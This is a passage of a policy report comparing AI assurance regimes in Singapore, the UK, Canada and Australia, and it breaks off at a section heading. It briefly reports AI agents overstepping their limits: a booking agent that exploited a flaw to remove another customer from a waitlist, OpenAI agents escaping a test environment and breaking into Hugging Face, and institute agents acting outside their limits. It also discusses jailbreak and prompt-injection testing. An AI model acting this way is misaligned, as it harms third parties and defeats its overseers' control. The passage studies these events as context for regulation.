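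AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* has 11 principles, each with a set of process checks, which are questions about how the company built and manages its system. The current web version has 106 checks in total. For three principles, the software can also run a technical test on the model.

| Principle | Process checks | Technical test |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 15 | No |
| Explainability | 1 | Yes |
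| Reproducibility | 10 | No |
| Safety | 17 | No |
| Security | 14 | No |
| Robustness | 10 | Yes |
| Fairness | 6 | Yes |
| Data governance | 4 | No |
| Accountability | 14 | No |
| Human agency and oversight | 9 | No |
| Inclusive growth, society and environment | 6 | No |

Each check connects a desired outcome to a process and to evidence that the company followed it. For example, one outcome under reproducibility is an adequate record of the system's decisions, and the process is to log inputs and outputs and keep them for a reasonable time. The AI Verify Foundation suggests log records as evidence, which can include whether a person accepted or rejected the AI's recommendation. A bank with such logs would know how often its loan officers overrule the model, and that frequency could decide whether the system is high-impact under South Korea's guidelines.

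The company answers "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to each item on the checklist and can add an explanation. A "yes" means the company has documents as evidence of the process, but the documents may be poor. An outside auditor can use the same checklist, though many companies will fill it in themselves.

AI Verify Foundation's *How It Works* explains that, for the technical tests, the company loads its model and test data into the software, which examines the model's outputs but not its inner workings. The explainability test ranks the inputs that most influence the model's predictions. The robustness test alters the data slightly and measures how far accuracy falls, and the fairness test compares error rates between groups of people. According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023), the toolkit was designed for models that perform tasks such as sorting cases into categories,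 and it cannot test a language model.

### A report without a pass mark

AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit Summary Report* (2023) is a sample report for an invented company whose model predicts whether borrowers will default. The version of the testing framework it used had 85 checks, and the company answered "yes" to 32, "no" to 29 and "not applicable" to 24. The company had not fully carried out the check that calls for assessing the system's risks in each specific use. A company can therefore obtain a complete AI Verify report without completing a risk assessment, although the report discloses the omission and recommends correcting it.

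The summary page lists all three technical tests as successful, but this means only that the software finished running. Later, the report gives the model's accuracy as 50%, no better than chance, and as 26% on altered data. Two measures of error differ between the sexes by 0.6 to 4 percentage points, and the company must decide whether that is acceptable. The model also uses race as an input, but the company chose to test fairness only by gender, so the report provides no information about racial bias.

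These mock data do not reflect on any real product. But a customer who read only the summary page of this 71-page report would not learn that the model was useless.

MDDI's *Singapore launches world's first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* described AI Verify at its launch as a way for developers to test their own systems and support their claims about them. It also warned that AI Verify did not set ethical standards or guarantee that a tested system was safe or unbiased. IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)* repeats both warnings, and the government has never presented AI Verify as a safety certificate.

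### Project Moonshot and the starter kit

The foundation offers a second open-source toolkit, Project Moonshot, for applications built on language models. It runs benchmarks, automates red teaming and produces a standard report (AI Verify Foundation, 2024). In a benchmark, the software sends the application a fixed set of prompts and scores the replies against reference answers or other criteria.

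Developers using this software still have to know what to test, so IMDA wrote a starter kit of voluntary guidelines. It consulted the public on the draft until 25 June 2025, according to EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*. AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* lists the four risks the draft covered: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial attack. A hospital chatbot, for instance, might invent a drug dose, encourage self-harm, reveal another patient's record or obey an attacker's command to ignore its instructions.

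IMDA released the kit in January 2026, and the AI Verify Foundation has since integrated it with Moonshot. A small company can now choose a risk from the kit and run a matching test without designing its own.

### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

IMDA and the foundation launched a pilot in February 2025 to learn how companies test applications in practice. It paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the participants were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other jurisdictions.

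The ground rules in AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) required each application to use at least one language or multimodal model and to be live or intended for release. An outside organisation had to test the whole application, not just the underlying model.

The 17 applications included Changi Airport's chatbot for travellers, a Standard Chartered tool that drafts emails to wealthy clients, software that screens job candidates and a service that checks messages for scams. Twelve were for staff and five were for outside users. A human was involved in the workflow in 12 of the 17.

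Each deployer decided which risks mattered most. They chose inaccurate output for 15 applications, breaches of industry rules and harmful content for nine each, unfair bias for five, and security for three. The measures varied with the risks. For the airport chatbot, one measure was the share of refused questions that it should have answered. For the recruitment tool, the testers used impact ratios, which compare how often candidates from different groups succeed.

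Thirteen of the 17 teams struggled to find suitable test data. Public benchmarks were little help in testing accuracy because none contains the correct answers to questions about, for example, a bank's internal policies. Testers used old records where they could and otherwise wrote or generated new cases. Five teams had trouble with confidentiality or security restrictions, and three found it hard to reproduce results because the same input could produce different answers.

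Human reviewers and language models each judged the answers in 13 or 14 cases, often together. A language model can score thousands of replies cheaply, but it makes mistakes, so testers compared its scores with those of human experts.

Most testers ran only a few hundred test cases, which is enough to find common faults but not rare ones. If an application fails once in 100 answers, 300 independent tests have a 95% chance of catching at least one failure. If it fails once in 10,000, the chance is only 3%. Catching a failure that rare with 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000 prompts, far more than the roughly 10,000 that Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI gives in a guest article in the pilot report. Ten thousand prompts would give a 63% chance.

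IMDA and the foundation wanted to learn about testing methods, so they did not ask to see the test results. This probably made companies more willing to submit live products, but it also means that neither the regulator nor the public can say how many of the 17 applications performed well.

### An example: summarising colonoscopy reports

Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital, entered an application that summarises doctors' colonoscopy reports. It uses a fine-tuned version of Anthropic's Claude to extract eight facts, such as the number and size of polyps, and to recommend, based on American guidelines, when the patient should return. The hospital hoped eventually to use it without a person checking every summary, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025).

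The two risks the hospital chose were that the summary would get a fact wrong and that the recommendation would depart from the guidelines. With either error, a patient who needed another examination in three years could be told to come back in ten.

SoftServe, a consulting firm, tested the application on about 100 anonymised reports for which medical experts had supplied the correct answers. It measured the accuracy of each of the application's eight facts, and then of its recommendation, against the experts' answers. It also looked for contradictions, such as a report of no adenomas (a type of polyp) that gave the size of the largest one. Finally, it turned the guidelines into computer code to check whether the recommendation followed from the facts. The testing took about 30 hours of staff time.

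Testing the facts separately caught errors that testing only the recommendation would have missed. The recommendation was sometimes right even though a fact was wrong, because several findings can lead to the same advice. SoftServe did not check whether the experts' own answers were consistent with the guidelines, so a few apparent mistakes could have been errors in those answers.

The scores are confidential, so the figures here are invented. If the recommendation was right in 96 of 100 reports, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 90% to 98%. If the hospital processed 5,000 reports a year, between 100 and 500 patients would get the wrong advice. The case study suggests using 1,000 reports to estimate accuracy in real use. With the same score on that many reports, the range would narrow to about 95–97%, or 150 to 250 patients. The hospital would need to test at least 1,000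 reports before it stopped checking summaries by hand.

The score also depends on whether the tester counts individual facts or whole reports. If the application gets each fact right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all eight facts right in only 85% of reports (0.98^8). A cautious doctor would want the 85% figure, though a seller could advertise the 98%. Neither figure shows whether the mistakes tend to bring patients back too early, which is a nuisance, or too late, which could be fatal.

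### The sandbox and the accredited testers

The pilot continued as the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which opened on 7 July 2025 (OECD, *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, 2026). Siew's *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents, detect prompt injections* (2025) reports that the sandbox extended the tests to AI agents, data leakage and prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into the text an application reads.

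By May 2026 the scheme had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). The total probably includes the pilot's 17 applications, since the foundation presented 13 new case studies that month. The new case studies include tests of an agent that helps companies hire, a legal research tool and a chatbot that offers emotional support to children. Changi General Hospital returned with a chatbot that answers junior doctors' questions about diagnosis and drug doses.

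Companies can find it hard to tell which AI testing firms are competent. On 14 October 2026 the foundation accredited its first five testing firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five had worked on the pilot. Applying is free, and accreditation lasts a year. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, said that accreditation recognises specific skills and does not mean a firm can test every type of system, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026).

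AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* states that an accredited firm's test does not guarantee safety or cover changes made afterwards. Accreditation also does not change the commercial incentives. The company that hires the tester agrees the scope of the test and is not obliged to publish a bad result.

### Testing AI agents

In January 2026 Teo announced the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos, according to MLex's *Singapore unveils first model governance framework for agentic AI* (2026). The framework guides organisations that deploy agents. The law firm HSF Kramer writes that it combines technical and non-technical controls to keep organisations accountable for what their agents do.

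Tech Edition's *Singapore expands AI deployment efforts with OpenAI, NVIDIA, Google and industry partners* reports that IMDA updated the framework in May with contributions from more than 50 organisations and added over ten case studies. Guidance cannot settle who is liable when an agent causes harm, and a legal working group published a separate paper on that question.

A starter kit for testing agents followed on 14 October. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports that IMDA consulted more than 20 companies on it, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The kit has four steps: identify the risks, design the tests, analyse the results and the agent's activity logs, and keep monitoring and retesting.

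The third step matters most, because an agent can reach the right result in the wrong way. Ng gave the example of an agent in Australia that was asked to book a gym class. It found a weakness in the booking system and removed somebody else from the waiting list. A test that checked only the outcome might have recorded a successful booking, but a tester who read the logs would see that the agent had changed another customer's entry without permission.

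As in Japan, voluntary guidance has the advantage of speed. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI software repository Hugging Face. Singapore had a testing guide for agents three months later, although IMDA was building on a framework it already had. The guide would not have bound OpenAI, however, and is mainly for companies that deploy agents.

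### Why companies take part

Testing helps some companies sell their products. Software firms made five of the pilot's 17 applications for their business clients, including a tool for investigating money laundering. A bank that buys such a tool will want evidence that it works, and an outside tester's report is more convincing than the seller's own. South Korea's Act gives assessed products priority in public procurement, but Singapore does not appear to do the same for tested products, so this incentive depends on what each buyer demands.

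Foreign rules give companies another reason to test voluntarily. The recruitment tool's testers calculated impact ratios by sex, race and the two combined, and New York City requires much the same calculation for automated hiring tools. IMDA has mapped AI Verify to the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and to the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST. Teo expects the NIST mapping to make it easier for businesses to meet their obligations in both countries, according to the AI Verify Foundation. The mapping saves a company from collecting the same evidence twice, but does not require foreign regulators to accept the result.

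Testing firms also benefit. The foundation offers to introduce accredited testers to customers, and the firms can help shape their industry's future standards.

Evidence of uptake is limited. More than 50 companies showed interest in the 2022 trial of AI Verify, but the foundation does not appear to publish how many companies have completed a report. Anyone can download the software without telling IMDA, so actual use could be higher than the known cases suggest. The 30 tested applications are a small, self-selected group.

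### Testing applications and testing models

The pilot's organisers argued that most work on AI testing concerned model safety, while hospitals and banks needed to know whether a complete application was reliable. They were right that a model test cannot answer that question, since Claude could do well on every public benchmark and still misread a local doctor's abbreviations.

Tests of an application also give limited evidence about its underlying model. SoftServe's colonoscopy test did not cover whether the model could help someone design a weapon or attack a power grid. Red-teaming an application can show that its model has a dangerous capability, but it can't reliably rule one out. If the airport chatbot wrote working attack code, the underlying model could evidently do so. If the chatbot refused, the refusal might have come from a filter the airport had added, and the same model could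 behave differently in another product.

Tests of agents come closer to measuring the model's dangerous abilities. An agent that finds and exploits a flaw in a booking system has shown some skill at hacking, regardless of what its deployer intended. But a deployer tests for what could go wrong in its own business and has little reason to find out how much damage the model could do with other tools. It also cannot compel the developer to provide a version without safeguards.

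Singapore's AI Safety Institute is responsible for testing models. In November 2024, it led a joint trial on a foundation model with its American and British counterparts. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the trial as a proof of concept for testing across borders, so it did not determine whether the model was safe. Singapore has no AI statute, so the institute probably has the same trouble getting access to closed models as its counterparts in South Korea and Japan, and more tests of applications would not solve that problem.

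### Stronger safeguards under study

The government has begun to suggest that voluntary testing may not be enough. During the 2026 budget debate, it said it would progressively strengthen safeguards for high-risk, high-impact systems such as frontier models, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia's briefing *Facilitating the Safe Adoption of AI* (2026). In September, Teo said AI might eventually need a safety regime like that of civil aviation (Lee, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*, 2026), where airlines must have their aircraft inspected.

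CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reports that on 6 October Teo's ministry was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reports that a month later her colleague Jasmin Lau told Parliament that the government was still working with industry, regulators and international partners to develop safeguards and standards for agents. The government does not appear to have published a bill or said which safeguards, if any, would be compulsory.

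Cybersecurity offers one precedent. By the end of 2027, owners of critical information infrastructure must obtain the highest level of Singapore's Cyber Trust Mark for certain other systems that support their business. The government could similarly require hospitals, banks and public agencies to have an accredited firm test their most consequential AI applications. It would first need to set pass marks, which AI Verify lacks, and decide who receives the results. Five accredited firms would struggle to test every such system each year, so the requirement would have to start with a short list of uses.

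## Government testing by agreement in the United Kingdom, and the unlegislated frontier bill

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute is one of the world's most experienced government bodies for testing frontier AI, but no law requires developers to let it test their models. It relies on their agreement and often tests models before release, whereas Singapore's voluntary schemes mostly test finished applications built on such models, such as hospital chatbots.

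The Labour Party promised in 2024 to introduce binding regulation for the companies that develop the most powerful AI models. By early December 2026 its government had not introduced a bill, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had indicated that international principles should come first.

### How the institute gets access to models

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and Labour ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is a research body inside government and has no regulatory powers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that the institute relies on developers' goodwill and that only legislation could change this. The government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, but neither is legally binding.

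In a typical pre-release test, a developer gives the institute's researchers access to a near-final model, usually through the developer's own servers. The researchers test the model, tell the developer what they found, and may test again after the developer makes fixes. Some developers also supply a version without the usual safeguards, so the researchers can see what users could do with the model if they bypassed those safeguards.

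### What the tests cover and what they have found

The institute mainly studies cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, the strength of a model's safeguards, and the risk that people lose control of a system. When ministers renamed it, they said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A good result from the institute is therefore no evidence that a model treats job applicants fairly.

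The institute measures a model's cyber skills partly by the length of task it can reliably complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by the minister for AI, reported results from May 2026 showing that this length had doubled every five months since late 2024 and that the newest models were well above the trend. At that rate, a task length of one hour would grow to about five hours after one year and 28 hours after two. The institute's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 had estimated a doubling time of about eight months, which would give only eight hours after two years.

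Longer tasks matter because a real attack has many steps, and a model that can complete only the first few is of little use to a criminal. But simulated networks often lack the alert defenders of a real company, so these figures measure what a model can do in favourable conditions and cannot be used to predict how many attacks will succeed.

The Trends Report also compared the safeguards of two models released six months apart. The testers looked for a "universal jailbreak", a method that defeats a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests, in this case about biology. They needed about 10 minutes for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one. That is a large improvement, although a determined group could easily spend that long.

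### What the institute publishes and what a company may refuse

The institute publishes research, general trends and some evaluations of named models. It also releases its testing software, Inspect, for free, and other national institutes use it. It shares some findings only with the developer, such as the exact prompts that defeated a safeguard, because they would help attackers. It has no duty to publish a result for every model, so when it publishes nothing about one, outsiders cannot tell whether the model did well, did badly or was never tested.

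Because testing is voluntary, a company can decline to submit a model, submit it two days before launch, or withhold the version without safeguards. It can also keep quiet about models that it uses only internally, and it can release a model even if the institute finds a serious fault. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, likewise warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the company and the public body disagree about safety.

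Before the 2024 election, the Commons science committee was already worried about the slow delivery of the access promised at Bletchley Park, Computer Weekly reported. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported on 25 September 2026 that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

### Seventeen days without early access

That second refusal resulted from a White House request, reported by Politico on 24 September, that American developers withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared them with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

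The Trump administration then reversed its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that developers could again give Britain early access without defying the administration. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the two reports.

A 17-day pause is short compared with the pace of AI development. With a doubling time of five months, the length of task a model can complete grows by only about 8% in that time. But if a developer allows two weeks for outside testing before release and keeps to its launch date, the pause uses up the whole testing period.

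The episode also showed that the institute can lose access because a foreign government objects, even if it has good relations with every developer. This weakness has little to do with the companies' own attitudes; Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on governments that same month to slow the development of frontier AI.

### The promised bill

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Two weeks after the election, the King read out the government's plans for new laws in the King's Speech. The government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on these developers. It published a long list of bills alongside the speech, but none was a frontier AI bill.

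In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, promised legislation within the following year. The Financial Times reported that Kyle planned to make the developers' voluntary agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, making it more independent of ministers. Around that time, *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right*, a Tony Blair Institute paper, said the government was drafting a bill on the public safety risks of frontier AI that would also support its plans for growth.

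The delays of 2025 are known mainly from press reports. In February the Guardian reported that ministers had planned to publish the bill before Christmas but had put it off, partly to stay in line with the new Trump administration and partly because they feared it would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June it reported that Kyle now wanted a "comprehensive" bill in the next session of Parliament, covering copyright as well as safety.

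Adding copyright to the bill probably made it harder to pass. Musicians, publishers and AI companies were in a bitter dispute over whether developers could train models on protected work without permission. Parliament could have required safety tests from a handful of companies without settling that dispute, but a combined bill would have had to wait for a compromise.

The next session opened with a King's Speech in 2026 and has brought no frontier AI bill so far. Burnham became prime minister in July and gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the Cabinet table.

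### What the bill was expected to require

The government never published a draft, so descriptions of "the frontier AI bill" rely on a few official sentences and a larger number of press reports.

| Part of the duty | Official statements, 2024 | Press reports, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Who would be covered | Developers of the most powerful models | Developers of large language models such as those behind ChatGPT |
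| What they would have to do | Meet unspecified "requirements" | Submit models for testing and keep their existing voluntary promises |
| Who would receive the results | Not stated | The institute, as an arm's-length body |
| What would happen after a breach | Not stated | Not reported |

Neither column contains a computing threshold or any other test of which models are powerful enough. The phrase "handful of companies" suggests a narrow law, perhaps even narrower than South Korea's rules on high-performance AI. But the bill would have gone further on outside testing, which South Korea's law leaves to the developer's choice.

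Giving the voluntary Seoul commitments legal force would not have been enough, because a company could have complied by setting itself a very high threshold for intolerable risk. A useful bill would have needed its own definition of intolerable risk or a regulator with the power to reject a company's definition.

### Parliament loses patience

After the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September 2026 to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She also asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

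Narayan's statement to Parliament three days later covered incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute itself. The institute's agents had acted outside their intended limits during a test with internet access. Narayan said existing good practice in security and monitoring would almost certainly have prevented all the incidents. This could be an argument for legislation, since some of the world's most expert organisations had not followed that practice voluntarily. The minister instead announced £115 million for biosecurity and for a government team to respond to incidents involving AI agents, and described the cyber security bill already before Parliament.

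A week later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The committee, which has members from both houses, also wanted bans on the most dangerous uses of AI and strong penalties for organisations that damage people's rights. It objected that large developers can pass liability to the businesses that deploy their systems, even when those businesses are badly placed to find the risks.

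The committee's bill would differ from the one in Labour's manifesto, which would apply to models based on how powerful they are. The committee was mainly concerned with uses, such as profiling prisoners, flagging workers for discipline and scanning faces in public. A law that only gave the institute access to frontier models would not help a worker wrongly accused by a small, simple program. Ministers could pass either bill without the other, so a promise of "an AI bill" is vague until they say which problem it would address.

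On 23 September, Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, the chair of the Commons business committee, that the government was considering the "full range of potential interventions". In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

Byrne's committee went into more detail on frontier AI. Before a hearing with Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, it asked whether companies should decide for themselves if a model is powerful enough to need independent testing (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026). In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November, it identified ten gaps in the British framework, including the lack of a statutory power to access models,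 independent checks on safety claims, compulsory incident reports and a power to stop a release. The committee also wants controls on models that developers use internally before release.

Copying South Korea's Article 32 would fill few of these gaps, because the article requires neither outside tests nor a maximum level of risk. Setting such a level is difficult everywhere. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for MPs, notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

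The government replied to the human rights committee on 20 November, six days after the two-month deadline. It emphasised the role of existing specialist regulators.

### The Manchester Compact

Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave the clearest account of the government's position to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, on 30 November 2026. The day before, the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, had written to warn him about AI companies' use of AI to build their next models. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes the transcript, in which Burnham quotes the directors' view that AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", although the directors remained highly uncertain. They also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could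 outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Burnham's answer was an international agreement. Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants its members to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails for it:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
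- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham told MPs that the independent experts might work inside the AI companies. The institute will publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham has offered the institute's help to other countries and to developers that want an independent evaluation.

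When asked about a British AI bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come before further national legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The government has set no timetable for a bill. Burnham accepted, however, that governments might need to start introducing safeguards before the G20 summit in November 2027.

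There are good reasons to want an international agreement before a British law. Frontier developers sell the same model in dozens of countries, and one set of tests would cost them less than twenty different sets. A British law would also do little about a dangerous model that people could download from elsewhere. But the G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, works by consensus and cannot make binding law. A compact acceptable to all its members may well be as general as the four guardrails, and each country would still have to decide who tests what and what to do about a company that refuses.

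The institute's results also suggest that Britain may not have time to wait. If the five-month trend continues, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete will grow about fivefold in the year before the November 2027 summit. A bill introduced in 2028 would need months in Parliament, and the next general election must take place by August 2029. The EU, California and South Korea all legislated without a global agreement, so Britain could pass a narrow law now and amend it later to match the compact.

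### What the cyber security bill would cover

Ministers often point to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government intends to pass. It would tighten security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extend those rules to data centres and managed IT providers, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

The bill's duties fall mainly on the possible victims of an attack. A hospital would have to consider that criminals might use AI against its network, but the developer of the model they used would have no duty under these rules to find out beforehand whether it could help them. The bill allows requirements to be added later, but Burnham acknowledged that it does not fully deal with the wider problems of AI.

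The November budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-based cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. More money would let the institute test more models if companies submit them.

### Access by consent or by law

The institute has achieved more through voluntary access than its legal position would suggest. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that its pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities. Developers benefit because government specialists find, free of charge, faults that could embarrass the company or hurt its customers. The work goes faster when a company's engineers explain how a safeguard is built and answer questions the same day. A law could hardly compel that kind of help, even if it compelled access to the model. A company forced to give access might send every answer through its lawyers and supply only what the statute lists.

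The AI Security Institute seems to value this relationship. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published the day after the Telegraph reported the American reversal, it wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and wanted to develop good practice with industry. The institute may sincerely believe this approach works, but it also has an obvious reason not to threaten companies whose consent it depends on.

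Consent is least reliable when a test would be most useful, because a developer that has seen worrying results in its own tests, or is racing a rival to launch, has the most to gain from skipping an outside one. Relying on consent could also affect what the institute publishes, since a developer might refuse access to its next model after a harsh public assessment of the current one. There is no public evidence that the institute has softened a finding for this reason, but a legal right of access would remove the suspicion.

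Parliament could keep much of the trust by separating the tester from the enforcer, roughly as British aviation does. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch has legal powers to obtain evidence but does not assign blame, and the Civil Aviation Authority regulates airlines. A minister or a new regulator could hold the power to demand access to a model, while the institute tested it and continued to work by agreement with any company that cooperated. Most companies would probably never receive a formal demand, because they would know that refusing the informal request gained them nothing.

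A British law would have limited power over the leading developers, most of which are American or Chinese. Britain can set conditions for offering a model to British customers, but it would struggle to obtain a model that a company has not offered there. If the test were slow, developers might launch in Britain later than elsewhere. A fixed testing period, such as 30 days from the date the company provides access, would limit that delay.

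Such a law would have helped only partly in September 2026. The White House made a request, which a company with a legal duty to the British government would have had good reason to decline. If the White House had issued a binding order instead, the companies would probably have obeyed it and held back their British launch. The institute would still have lost its early access to the models, but no untested model would have gone on sale in Britain.

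The institute can test open models without consent once developers release them, but by then it is too late to prevent harm. A Chinese developer with no British business could ignore a demand for earlier access. A power of access would therefore matter most for closed models from companies that want British customers.

Any law that forced companies to hand over dangerous models would also have to bind the institute, because its 2026 incident showed that government testers can lose control of an agent too. The institute has since restricted internet access during tests and added real-time monitoring. A statute could make such measures mandatory and require an outside body to inspect them. Developers and the American government would then have less reason to object on security grounds.

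Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute should rely less on early access. It could set requirements for private British testing firms, which the UK Accreditation Service would certify, and do more research on subjects such as tracing the actions of AI agents. This work would be useful, but it would not solve the problem of access. A private firm also needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and has less influence than a government if the developer refuses.

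## Binding rules withdrawn in Canada and Australia, and Australia's return to them

Canada and Australia got further than Britain towards binding AI rules before they stopped. Canada's government put a bill before Parliament in 2022, and it lapsed in January 2025. Australia's government proposed ten "mandatory guardrails" in September 2024 and set them aside in December 2025. Eleven months later, after an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website, the Australian government again announced binding duties, but only for companies that develop the most advanced models.

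### What Canada's bill would have required

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten federal privacy law. AIDA would have covered businesses that developed AI systems, made them available or managed their operation in international or interprovincial trade. It would have exempted federal government institutions, but a 2019 directive already requires most federal departments to complete an algorithmic impact assessment before they automate decisions about people.

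Under AIDA, a business would first have had to assess whether its system was "high-impact". If it was, the business had to set up measures to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of harm or biased output, and monitor whether those measures worked. It had to keep records, including its reasons for the classification, and publish a plain-language description of the system. If use of the system caused or was likely to cause material harm, the business had to tell the minister as soon as feasible.

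"Harm" meant physical or psychological harm to a person, damage to property, or economic loss to a person. The definition left out damage to groups or to society, which critics considered a serious gap. "Biased output" meant output that treated someone worse, without justification, on a ground protected by Canadian human rights law, such as race or sex.

The minister could order a business suspected of a breach to carry out an audit or pay an independent auditor to do it. Failing to assess and mitigate risks was itself an offence, with a maximum fine of C$10 million (about US$7 million) or 3% of global revenue, whichever was greater. South Korea's Act imposes no direct fine for the same failure.

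The bill's main weakness was that it did not specify which systems were high-impact. The government would have decided that later by regulation, and it expected to spend about two years consulting on the details. In November 2023 the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments that named seven classes of high-impact system, including AI used in employment decisions, health care, policing and the moderation of online content. They also added duties for general-purpose systems. Before release, a developer would have had to assess the adverse effects of foreseeable uses, take measures against them and test whether the measures worked.

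A House of Commons committee was still considering the bill when Justin Trudeau announced on 6 January 2025 that he would resign as prime minister and that Parliament would be prorogued. Prorogation ended every government bill that had not yet become law.

### Australia's ten guardrails

Australia's proposals never became a bill. The industry minister, Ed Husic, published them for consultation on 5 September 2024, with three options for putting them into law: amending existing laws sector by sector, passing a framework law that other laws would refer to, or passing a single AI act. Whichever option the government chose, companies would have had to:

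1. establish and publish an accountability process
2. run a risk management process to identify and mitigate risks
3. protect their AI systems and manage the quality and origin of data
4. test models and systems before release and monitor them afterwards
5. make meaningful human oversight possible
6. tell people when they are dealing with AI or its output
7. give affected people a way to challenge a decision
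8. share information with other companies in the supply chain
9. keep records that outsiders can check
10. undergo a conformity assessment to show that they comply.

The second, fourth and tenth guardrails together would have created a fairly complete assessment duty. A company selling software that ranks job applicants, for example, would have had to identify how the software could discriminate, test it against criteria set in advance, and obtain a conformity assessment before launch. The developer, an outside body or a regulator could have carried out the conformity assessment, and a significant change to the system would have required a new one.

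The guardrails would have applied to AI used in high-risk settings and to general-purpose models of any size. Companies would have judged whether a setting was high-risk from principles such as the severity of the effect on people's rights, health or safety. The general-purpose category was much too broad because its proposed definition had no computing threshold. A small free model that a student could adapt for several tasks would have faced the same ten requirements as the most capable model.

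The National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 dropped this approach in favour of existing laws and a new AI safety institute. According to the Australian Department of Industry's *Keep Australians safe*, which sets out the plan's approach to risk, every organisation that develops or uses AI is responsible for identifying and responding to harms, and the government will introduce targeted laws where needed. Accepting this responsibility does not require an organisation to write an assessment.

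| | Canada's AIDA, as introduced in 2022 | Australia's guardrails, 2024 | Australia's plan, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Businesses responsible for high-impact systems | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI and of any general-purpose model | Developers of the most advanced models |
| Risk assessment | Identify, assess and mitigate harm and bias | Risk management process | Yes, details not announced |
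| Testing | No express duty | Before release and in use | Independent evaluation |
| Incident reports | To the minister, for material harm | Not a separate guardrail | Rapid and compulsory |
| Maximum penalty | C$10 million or 3% of global revenue for most breaches | Not settled | "Significant", amount not announced |

### Why the two governments retreated

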